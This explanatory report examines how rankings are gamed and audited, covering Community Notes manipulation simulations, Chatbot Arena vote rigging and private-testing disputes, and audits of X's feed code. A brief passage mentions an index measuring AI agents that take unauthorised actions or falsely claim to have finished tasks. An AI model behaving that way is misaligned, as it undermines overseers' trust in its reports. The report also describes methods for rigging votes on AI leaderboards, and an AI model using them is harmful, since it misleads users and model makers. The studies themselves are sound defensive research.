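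Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only when three conditions hold. The feature the rule measures must be only loosely connected to what the operator wants to know. People must be able to change that feature without unreasonable effort or expense. And the change must lead to a wrong decision, rather than correcting a mistake or making the person more deserving. They conclude that these conditions rarely all hold for decisions about individuals, because most people can change the data only by changing how they behave.

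Votes, reviews and clicks meet the conditions much more often.

| Input | Connection to what people really think | Ease of altering it | Result of altering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Close if a real person cast it sincerely, none if a bot did | Very easy where accounts are free | Wrong, because one person counts many times |
| Written review | Close if the writer was a customer | Easy, since a language model can write hundreds | Wrong, unless the business earned better reviews by improving |
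| Click or like | Loose, since people also click on things that annoy them | Very easy | Wrong |
| Long record of varied activity | Indirect, as evidence that the account is genuine | Slow, and costly if the operator checks identities | Wrong if the record is fake |

But if an input is this easy to fake, people can often game it without knowing the rule. The owner of a thousand fake accounts doesn't need a formula to know that likes help a post. Secrecy only makes the attack less efficient. In the earlier example of the dealer in fake votes, a buyer who knew the weights got two and a half times as much influence per dollar, but a buyer who didn't know them could get the same influence by spending two and a half times as much.

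Cofone and Strandburg also argue that disclosure can be partial. They cite a 2014 account of Reddit, a discussion site whose users vote posts up and down. Reddit had published its code except for "vote fuzzing", which it kept secret to protect the voting from spam bots. The site evidently thought it could safely publish its ranking formula but not its defence against bots.

### Community Notes

X goes further than Reddit did by publishing both the code and the ratings data for Community Notes, its system for adding corrections to misleading posts. Any contributor can propose a note, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful.

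Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the central calculation, which Meta also uses. The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating across the site, and $i_u$ is how generously this user tends to rate. $f_u$ represents the user's viewpoint and $f_n$ the note's slant, usually on a roughly left–right political scale. If both have the same sign, the user is likely to approve of the note. $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everybody's viewpoint. The algorithm chooses these numbers to fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. X normally shows a note if $i_n$ is above 0.40.

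The effect is easiest to see on a graph with each rater's viewpoint along the bottom and the rating up the side. The algorithm draws the best straight line through the points. The line's slope gives the note's slant, and its height in the middle gives the helpfulness. (The real algorithm also subtracts the averages and applies the penalty.) Suppose 95 raters at +0.5 call a note helpful (a rating of 1) and 5 raters at −0.5 call it unhelpful (0). The note has 95% approval, but the line rises from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5, so its height in the middle is only 0.5. If the 5 opponents had also called the note helpful, the height would be 1. Adding another thousand supporters at +0.5 would make no difference, so a large number of bots that all vote the same way achieves very little.

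A cleverer group could build up accounts with opposite rating histories and then have all of them support the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated this with real data on 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings. They gave 100 fake accounts different target viewpoints and had each rate 100 existing notes accordingly. The accounts ended up spread across most of the political range. The researchers then calculated how many coordinated ratings a recent note would need to pass the threshold. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores needed fewer than 10, but none of the notes that raters had clearly judged unhelpful could pass with so few.

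They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, which few people would guess without the formula. This can happen when the note's existing raters all come from one side and the new rater is further out on that side, because the new rating tilts the line and so raises it in the middle.

Their estimate of the cost shows how little of it depends on secrecy. The cost of manipulating one note is

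$$C = c_m + n_v n_a c_a + n_v c_v$$

where $c_m$ is the cost of a model that predicts a note's slant from its text, $n_v$ is the number of ratings needed, $n_a$ the number of accounts needed per rating, $c_a$ the cost of an account and $c_v$ the cost of casting one rating. An account needs a phone number, at about $3 a month, and a rating takes about 5 cents' worth of somebody's time. Ten ratings therefore cost about $30.50. The prediction model costs almost nothing, because anyone can train one on X's published data.

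Hiding the code and data would increase only $c_m$, and Selvam and colleagues do not estimate by how much. The increase might be small, since an attacker who reads the news can usually tell which party a note favours and could have one account rate like a Republican and another like a Democrat. But the attacker could no longer check that the accounts had ended up in the right places, and might waste some of them.

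X chose a defence that works even when attackers know about it. X asks a sample of contributors to rate a note, recalculates the score from those ratings alone and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose who is in the sample, so if it contained 1% of contributors, they would need about 100 times as many accounts. That would raise the cost of the ten-rating attack from $30.50 to about $3,000. X has released this defence in its public code.

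An attack on the live system would probably cost more than $30.50, because the simulation left out X's other safeguards. These include a search for accounts that often rate the same notes, so a group that reused its accounts would become easier to detect. Real users would also rate a note that wrongly appeared, and might vote it down. But the researchers used a simple method to choose the fake ratings, and a better method might need fewer. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, X's parent company, so they have an interest in showing that the new defence works.

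Attackers can also try to suppress notes. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated bad raters reduced the number of published notes from the group they targeted, and a filter meant to exclude unhelpful raters failed. The system was more vulnerable when ordinary raters favoured their own side. A sudden fall in one side's published notes could be a warning sign, but somebody would have to label the notes independently, because the algorithm's estimates of which side a note belongs to can be inaccurate.

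The two studies show that openness helps defenders as well as attackers. Selvam and colleagues used the public data to find the weakness, and X had a defence in place before their paper came out. If the system had been secret, an attacker might still have found the weakness by trial and error, but outside researchers would have been much less likely to find it first. Neither study shows that anyone has manipulated Community Notes in these ways, or that a secret version would have been safer.

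### How long secrecy helps

Hiding the general formula helps least, because people can usually guess what it rewards. Hiding the weights helps more, but they are hard to hide from anyone who can see many results. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed several months to work out a lender's whole algorithm, and a single weight or threshold would take much less time.

Attackers can work out a simple secret rule quickly. Suppose a website removes votes from accounts younger than a secret cut-off, set between 1 and 365 days, but waits two weeks to do so. An attacker votes from 30 accounts with ages spaced evenly across the year, and two weeks later knows the cut-off to within about 12 days. A second round with 11 accounts finds it exactly, four weeks after the first votes. If the site publishes only a total that moves for many other reasons, the attacker will need more rounds. A filter that combines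 dozens of signals would take much longer to work out and could change in the meantime.

Frequent rule changes do not fully solve the problem, though. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, an operator refitted its rule after every round of gaming and was still switching between two bad rules after 1,000 rounds. A rule designed from the start to account for gaming had less than a hundredth of the error of either bad rule.

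Secrets also leak, and leaks become more likely as more people know the secret. Colombia's formula was unlikely to stay hidden from the public for long once officials in hundreds of municipalities had a pamphlet explaining it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenya study, points out that even a trial disclosure to a few users can spread to everyone and can't be undone. It suggests that operators estimate the damage without disclosing anything, by paying a sample of users to change various behaviours and measuring how easily they do it. In the 2025 results, this method predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. For the standard rule it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64, so an operator may sincerely overestimate the harm of disclosure.

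Raw votes need protection mainly while they can still affect the result. X releases its ratings after 48 hours, so attackers have to predict a new note's position instead of looking it up. It fixes a note's status after two weeks. If X kept the ratings secret until then, attackers couldn't see a note's ratings while its status could still change. But they could still train their prediction model on older notes, and critics would have to wait longer to check anything.

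The abuse filter gains most from secrecy. Even there, the evidence supports keeping the tests secret only for weeks or months at a time, and only if the operator keeps changing them and tells few people what they are. Requiring a phone number or sampling raters at random still protects against gaming after people have read the code.

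## Chatbot Arena: both kinds of manipulation measured on one leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by blind votes, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. Some researchers have simulated how dishonest voters could change its ranking, and others have documented how its operator treated the companies whose models it ranks. Figures on both threats exist for few other aggregators.

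### How blind votes become a ranking

Arena tells visitors which two models they compared only after they vote. It can't simply count each model's wins, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look better than it is. It uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. This gives each AI model $i$ a score $r_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

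A model 100 points ahead of another should therefore win 64% of their comparisons, and one 10 points ahead should win 51.4%. A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

The method can compare two models that were never matched against each other. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 points ahead of C, then A should beat C 76% of the time. A vote can therefore also change the scores of models that weren't in the comparison. If B beats C several times, B's score rises, and A's rises with it because A has a record of beating B.

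First place is good publicity, and companies compete hard for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google took it on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on the 20th and Google took it back the next day. The paper adds that a company with several finished versions of a model may choose which one to release based on a clear lead on Arena. Any lead is enough for first place, even one of 10 points, which no single visitor would notice.

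### What dishonest voters could do

The main protection against biased voting is that voters don't know which model wrote each answer. Huang and colleagues showed that this protection is weak in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). A simple program using little more than word counts could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. They also simulated attackers on an offline copy of Arena, using about 1.7 million real votes. The attackers voted for their chosen model when they recognised it and otherwise didn't vote.

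| Move in the simulated ranking | Rigged votes | Conversations the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Third to second | 903 | 60,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues say that moving a leading model up or down one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. In their results, this held for six of the eight one-place moves among the top five, while the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. The more votes a model already has, the harder it is to move. The third-placed model had 77,509, which helps explain why pushing it down one place took the most new votes.

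The number of conversations an attacker needs is a bigger obstacle than the number of votes. Arena chooses the models at random, so moving the fifth-placed model to first would take about 66 conversations for every useful vote. Thousands of conversations from one account are also easier to notice than a few dozen votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker could waste far fewer votes. Any vote can affect any model's score, so the attacker can help a model by voting in comparisons where it doesn't appear. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, a model could rise after only hundreds of rigged votes. Counted the same way, the simpler attack of voting only where the model appears needed at least 10,000 to gain one place. In one simulation, about 27,000 ordinary new votes raised a small model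 by one place, while rigging the new votes raised it by 15.

Neither team attacked the live site, and both warned Arena in 2024, months before they published. Arena staff helped with Huang and colleagues' study and supplied the simulation software. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard in this way. That statement is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a successful attacker would have avoided notice.

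Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking a leaderboard without defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the model. Arena already had some defences, including bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and a filter that discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. It was also adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

Another proposal was to ignore or discount votes on questions that somebody had already asked. An attacker would then have to prepare a new question for every conversation, at about $2.20 each, or about $450,000 for the attack that needed 206,000 conversations. The rule would work just as well if everybody knew about it, but less well against a company promoting its own model, since the company has easier ways to recognise that model's answers. Huang and colleagues also accept that no defence would stop an attacker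 rich enough to hire large numbers of real people.

### A defence that publishes a false ranking

Another proposal depends on misleading the public. A careful attacker would also vote in comparisons that don't involve the chosen model, to look like an ordinary visitor. If these extra votes were random, a statistical test could catch the attacker, because honest visitors tend to prefer some models to others. But an attacker who checks the leaderboard can vote for the more popular model about as often as honest visitors do. In the experiments, this easily defeated the test.

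Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that the operator add random noise to the scores before showing them to each user. Honest users choose the answer they like, so their votes still follow the true scores. An attacker who copies the leaderboard follows the noisy scores instead and becomes easier to detect.

Suppose that model X is really 100 points ahead of model Y, but the leaderboard shows Y ahead by 100. Honest visitors choose X 64% of the time, and the attacker chooses Y 64% of the time. After 20 comparisons between X and Y, a typical attacker's voting record would be about 25 times as likely for an attacker as for an honest visitor. If the true gap were 10 points and the leaderboard reversed it, the operator would need nearly 2,000 comparisons to be equally sure. Noise small enough to be harmless is therefore not much use for detecting attackers.

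Huang and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy as the average number of places by which the noise moved a model's rank. The loss grew with the amount of noise, and larger amounts changed the order significantly. The paper recommends no particular amount. To illustrate with a simple calculation, suppose two models are 10 points apart and the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to each score. The leaderboard will then show them in the wrong order 24% of the time.

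The harm to outside scrutiny is harder to measure and probably more serious. Under this defence, the published order isn't supposed to match the votes, so a critic who found a mismatch would have proved nothing. An operator that moved a customer's model up two places could blame the noise. Two visitors couldn't catch the operator by comparing what they saw, since each might see a different leaderboard.

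The operator would also have to stop publishing the votes, because anyone who had them could calculate the true scores. Both research teams ran their simulations on votes that Arena had released, and so did the critics who later investigated Arena. Publishing the true scores after a few months would help critics, but it would also help attackers, because the relative popularity of older models changes slowly. An examiner could check the true scores in confidence, so this defence is more suitable for an operator that has an examiner. Arena's published policies don't mention such noise.

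### What the critics found, and Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 makers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and acknowledge how much work the organisers put into the site. LMArena, which had an obvious interest of its own, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

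In private testing, a company could enter an unreleased model under a false name, collect votes and learn its score, and Arena published nothing unless the company released that model. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google between January and March. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, Meta's total was 43. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories, and concluded that Arena had told only some makers that they could test several variants.

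LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any maker could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said larger companies tested more models because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI. Singh and colleagues count four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard. They say they entered these variants for the study and that Cohere had never tested privately before.

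The evidence supports part of this reply. Willison (2024) quoted the policy in April 2024, and the passage allows anonymous tests of unreleased models but doesn't mention testing many variants at once. LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all model makers may do this, which suggests that the existing one did not. A company that had read the policy could have known about private testing without realising that a rival might enter 27 models and publish one score.

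### How much private testing can raise a score

Scores depend partly on luck, so the best of several test results tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a maker that can discard its unlucky results still benefits from the noise.

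The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports one simulation in which testing 10 variants adds about 100 points and another in which testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena pointed out that such results depend on how much the simulated variants differ, a value the researchers had chosen. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

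A rough calculation supports LMArena about the part of the gain that comes from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. On average, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would then look about 13 points better than it is. If it received another 27,000 votes after its release, only about a tenth of this error would remain. But a newly released model gets most of its publicity in its first days, when it has few new votes.

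The part of the gain that comes from real differences between variants lasts. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, choosing the best of 27 would raise the true score by about 28 points compared with choosing at random. Singh and colleagues found possible evidence of this when they entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Luck could explain much of that gap too.

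LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help makers find their best model. That is fair if the version people like best on Arena is also the best for other purposes. But it may instead be the version whose style appeals most to Arena's voters. A rival that doesn't test privately also can't make the same choice.

Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 called "Experimental", which was not the version people could download. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its policy.

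### Retired models and unequal data

Arena can also retire a model by no longer showing it to voters. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it. Its official list of retired models contained 47, so it had retired at least 158 without listing them. About 64% of the silently retired models were open ones, which anyone can download. LMArena didn't dispute these counts and promised to mark retired models clearly.

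Retiring models can also distort the ranking. If visitors ask more programming questions this year than last, a model retired last year keeps a score based on different, possibly easier, questions. And if too few of the remaining models have been compared with the same opponents, the Bradley–Terry method has little basis for ranking them against each other.

Makers whose models appear more often also get more information, because they usually run the models on their own servers and can see the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, together received 29.7%. In early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for any model from Reka, a small company.

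LMArena said that open models had 40.9% of the comparisons and accused the study of leaving many of them out. The figures differed mostly because the two sides used different categories. Singh and colleagues counted "fully open-source" models separately, at 8.9%, and adding this to the 29.7% gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. According to its later policies, the calculation corrects for this, so a model doesn't gain points merely by appearing more often.

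More data could still help a company train its next model to win on Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by an AI, so the result doesn't measure how much a model would gain with human voters. That is a good reason not to apply the figure to the leaderboard, but the questions resemble those Arena's visitors ask, and some gain with human voters is plausible.

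The unequal access also undermined Arena's argument for secrecy. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, said it shared only 20% of its data with the public to reduce the risk that makers would tailor their models to it. But the makers with the most to gain from tailoring already had the questions sent to their own models, so the policy mainly kept data from small makers and outside critics.

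### How the practices came to light

The investigation started with Cohere, which entered a model in October 2024. Its researchers noticed that the model appeared less often than the large companies' models. They raised this with Arena in November and learned in those discussions that some makers were privately testing several variants. In December, Arena published a policy promising consistent sampling. The researchers thought they still saw differences, so they began to collect evidence.

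Most of the 2 million comparisons came from files that Arena had released, and the leaderboard's public history showed how many votes each model was gaining. Arena also gave Cohere 43,000 comparisons involving Cohere's own models. None of these sources revealed the private variants, so the researchers found them by collecting 5,800 random comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025 and working out who had made the models with unfamiliar names.

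This suggests that public data can reveal only part of what an operator does. Outsiders could count appearances and retirements from published files, but they needed a tip from inside the process to know to look for private testing. Only Arena and Meta had the scores of Meta's private variants, so only they could calculate how much Meta had gained by choosing among them.

Discovery was also slow for such an open site. The study's data begin in January 2024, and at least five months passed between Cohere's first questions and the end of its investigation. In the earlier formula for weighing secrecy against publication, this delay makes hidden skewing so harmful.

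### Who manipulated the ranking

Meta chose to test 27 variants and to enter a version designed to please voters. This fits the definition of gaming, since a leaderboard of publicly available models wasn't meant to reward a version the public couldn't get. Arena's rules made this easier, but that doesn't mean Arena allowed it in order to help a favoured company. Google and Amazon also tested several variants, and nobody has shown that they did more than use a service Arena offered.

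Arena itself decided how often to show each model, which models to retire and whether to announce their retirement. If Singh and colleagues are right, it broke its own published policy, which is the first form of skewing, by sampling models inconsistently and silently retiring some that didn't meet its stated conditions for retirement. Arena replied that its policy allowed extra appearances for the best models, which addresses part of the sampling complaint but not the names missing from the list of retired models.

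There is no good evidence for the second form, in which an operator chooses a rule because of whom it favours. The researchers had no internal messages, and they suggest that some of the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large companies. A small academic team that wanted popular models on its site might have ended up with the same inequalities as one that wanted to help Google, and they would harm a small model maker either way.

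Researchers have demonstrated vote rigging only in simulations, whereas the case against the operator and the most ambitious model makers rests partly on what they actually did. Vote rigging could still have a larger effect than the practices that Singh and colleagues documented. A few thousand rigged votes could move a model from fifth place to first, while the luck in private testing is probably worth little more than 10 points.

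### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five demands. Arena restated its rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, which fully meets one of the demands.

| Demand in 2025 | Policy in April 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Makers get private results and may withdraw an unreleased model, but can't stop the test of a public one | No |
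| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Makers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or both worse and more expensive than others | No |
| Choose models for comparison fairly, with priority to those whose scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with more appearances for new or leading ones | Partly |
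| List every retired model | A public list | Yes |

Arena has also reduced the benefit of a lucky score in private testing. It marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. In 2025 LMArena planned to do this only when a maker tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rule covers any model that Arena tested anonymously, but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

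The policy also addresses what happened with Llama 4. A maker that wants a score before its model is publicly available must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Another Arena policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is undated but probably newer, since it also covers AI agents. It keeps this condition and still sets no limit on private variants.

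Arena has become more open about its method in some ways and less open in another. It has published its ranking code and the full history of its leaderboards, and it keeps a public log of changes. In October 2026, for example, the *Leaderboard Changelog* described a new way of measuring how reliably AI agents use the command line and reported that many models' positions had changed as a result.

In its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that anyone could reproduce it. By 8 September, LMArena (2025) had replaced that policy with one that promised only "a fraction" of its data, and the 2026 policy uses the same words. In both later policies, LMArena still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard.

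With a fraction of the votes, an auditor can catch large errors but not small ones. If Arena released a random fifth of the votes, the margin of error on each score would be about 2.2 times as wide, so a margin of 5 points would grow to about 11. The auditor would also have to trust Arena to choose the fifth at random. Past leaderboards don't help, because they show the results but not the votes that produced them.

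### The companies that pay Arena

Arena started selling evaluations to AI companies in September 2025. In January, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, that sales were running at $30 million a year, and that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI. By June, annualized sales had reached $100 million, according to Constantin (2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

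Arena now earns part of its money from the companies whose models it ranks. None of the evidence shows that a customer has bought a better rank, and Arena has a strong reason not to sell one, because its evaluations would lose much of their value if people stopped trusting the leaderboard. But it also has a new reason to keep large customers happy. Neither the policy of April 2026 nor the undated one mentions the paid service or explains how Arena keeps it separate from the ranking.

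Arena is relying less on votes that outsiders can count. According to its *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 it introduced rankings by reward models, AI systems that predict people's preferences based on millions of past votes. A critic would need the reward model as well as the votes to check one of these rankings. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, several OpenAI models led the preliminary version and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. That order may well be right, but visitors can't check it by counting votes.

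## Can the public detect a skewed result without seeing the whole rule?

Outsiders could investigate Chatbot Arena because it had released a large number of votes. X, by contrast, has published much of the code that ranks posts in its For You feed but keeps private what each user reads, likes and skips. A critic can therefore read part of the rule but can't rerun it on the real inputs.

### Five versions of X's code

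Twitter (now X) first published its ranking code in March 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described the release as highly redacted and incomplete, though nothing in it looked inauthentic. The weights were in a companion repository. A reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author reacted to the reply.

Later releases treated the weights differently.

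| Release | Ranking weights | Other important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | In a companion repository | Trained models and their data |
| September 2025 | All zero, with the real values stored elsewhere | Trained models, instructions to Grok (X's language model) |
| January 2026 | Withheld | Trained model and its data |
| May 2026 | Withheld | Parts needed to build the program |
| August 2026 | Published | Systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules |

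In January 2026 X said it had left the weights out of its timeline algorithm release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the release lacked the model needed to run the code. The German news site heise online concluded in *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* that outsiders still couldn't check whether X favoured particular political content.

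The May release had the same problem. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the code referred to more than sixty named values in a module that X had not included. One was called REPORT_WEIGHT, so a reader could tell that X gave some weight to the chance of a user reporting a post, but not how much. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* adds that X released a smaller model than the one it uses.

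X finally published the weights in August. Its head of product, Keith Coleman, said outsiders could now run the ranker themselves, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Spammers presumably wanted the weights as much in August as in January, so either the security risk was smaller than X had suggested, or X decided openness was worth some extra spam.

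### What the missing weights hid

Suppose X's model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply from a particular user, and gives post B a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. B ranks above A only if a reply is worth more than 2.5 likes. Until August, the 2026 code did not show whether X weighted replies that heavily.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of X's August code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. X added another 15 to the reply weight for original posts by "mutuals", people the user follows who also follow the user.

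| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | A |
| Like 1, reply 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | B |
| August 2026, neither author a mutual | 0.10 | 0.175 | B |
| August 2026, only A's author a mutual | 0.25 | 0.175 | A |

X could have moved between any of these rows without changing a line of the code it published in January or May.

The August release also helped correct the belief that one report cancelled 468 likes, which many users had inferred from a report's weight of −234. JOPR points out that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. Reports are far rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect.

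X has kept changing the weights. *X AI Algorithm Update*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with Claude's help, lists five values since August for the penalty applied to the chance that a user will mark a post "not interested". The penalty rose from 43.2 points to 55.72 by early December. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79. But it rose relative to the weight for copying a post's link, which stayed at 20 points. A critic therefore needs the full list of weights at each date to work out who gained.

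Even the December code is incomplete. X now labels posts that fish for replies and, according to its notes, the ranking ignores the predicted replies to those posts. Mick found that the final switch for this was missing from the public code, and could only guess that X had turned it on.

### An audit that worked backwards from the feed

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, audited the September 2025 version of X's older repository. Reading all of its roughly 615,000 lines in order would have been impractical, so they started with the code that assembles the feed and traced each decision back to the code or data that produced it. They ignored code that the feed no longer used, and recorded a "dead-end" wherever working code depended on something X had not released.

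They sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and the numbers | Removal of posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic but not the numbers X uses | The 30 ranking weights |
| Interface only | A request to a hidden system, and the form of its answer | The model that predicts likes and replies |
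| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra ways of reaching users |

To show how the public and hidden parts of X's ranking combine, Bekavac and Mayer followed a paying user's reply as it was considered for someone who doesn't follow that user. An outsider can see that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. A hidden model then predicts 15 kinds of reaction, and hidden weights combine them into a score. The public code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56% of it. Both multipliers are defaults that X can override.

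Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends, including the ranking models, the instructions to Grok and the criteria for evergreen content. The parts that decide which posts to remove and how to rank the rest were mostly in the two least visible classes. All 30 weights were zero by default, so running the formula as published would have given every post a score of zero.

Checking which code the feed still used prevented some false accusations. In 2023, X's code multiplied a paying author's scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 feed no longer used those boosts, though parts of the old code remained in the repository. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in such abandoned code, and say they would have mistaken them for dead-ends if they hadn't checked whether the code was still in use. X's ranking model still takes as an input whether an author has paid.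 Scoring the same posts with and without the paid badge would test whether this changes their ranking, but an outsider would need the model to do it.

The audit also found that Grok could label each post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for statistics, and nothing in the public ranking code contradicts this. But the system can log how many left, right and neutral posts it showed each user. The audit could not establish whether X had turned this logging on, or whether other software used the logs.

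This is good evidence of which mechanisms the released code contained, but weak evidence of what users saw, because Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they could not tell which parts X was running, with what settings or with what effect. They did not examine the newer repository, where X has since published its weights. Even if X also published its instructions to Grok, outsiders could not fully check Grok's labels, because a language model can label the same post differently the second time. An auditor would also need the labels X stored at the time.

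Old code can mislead critics in another way. Amnesty International's *X's Recommender System and the 2024 Racist Riots* (2025) used X's published code to assess the platform's role in spreading hatred after the murder of three girls in Southport, England. Amnesty argued that a system designed to reward replies would favour inflammatory posts. The argument is plausible, but the newest public code was about a year old when the riots began, and Musk had said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every day or two.

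### Is the published code the code X runs?

Musk promised in July 2026 that outside reviewers would examine X's working system and confirm that it matched the public code, according to Social Media Today's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*. Business Standard reports that researchers reviewed the code before the August release. Such a review could catch errors and omissions, but it doesn't show that X's servers run the same code.

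Outsiders could look for a mismatch themselves by asking volunteers to record their feeds, running X's public ranker on the same posts and comparing the order. But they would lack most of each volunteer's history, and X may test different settings on different users. The 2025 code also had an option, off by default, to add random noise to the weights for each user every day. So only a large discrepancy would justify asking X for an explanation.

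In August, X also began testing a tool that lets some users download the labels that might limit their reach. One person's file can't show whether X treats a political party unfairly, but a few thousand volunteers could pool their files, much as Venezuela's election witnesses pooled their tally sheets, and compare the rate of spam labels across parties. They would have to check by hand whether the labelled posts were spam, since one party's supporters might post more of it.

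### Did Twitter boost Elon Musk's posts?

In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had complained after his post about the Super Bowl got fewer views than President Biden's. Engineers then changed the system to multiply the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000, according to Platformer's sources inside the company.

The code Twitter published the following month contained a label called "author_is_elon", along with labels for Democrats and Republicans. The technology executive Anil Dash told Fortune, in *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers, jeers, confusion* (2023), that the explanation was probably boring. Twitter said it used the labels only for statistics, and soon deleted them.

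Statistics can still influence a ranking if engineers use them to decide which changes to keep. Suppose they test 20 changes, each of which randomly raises or lowers Musk's views by about 5%, and reject every change that lowers them. They would keep about ten changes, which raise his views by an average of 4% each and nearly 50% together. Musk's name need not appear anywhere in the code they keep. There is no evidence that Twitter did this, but an audit of the ranking code alone could not rule it out.

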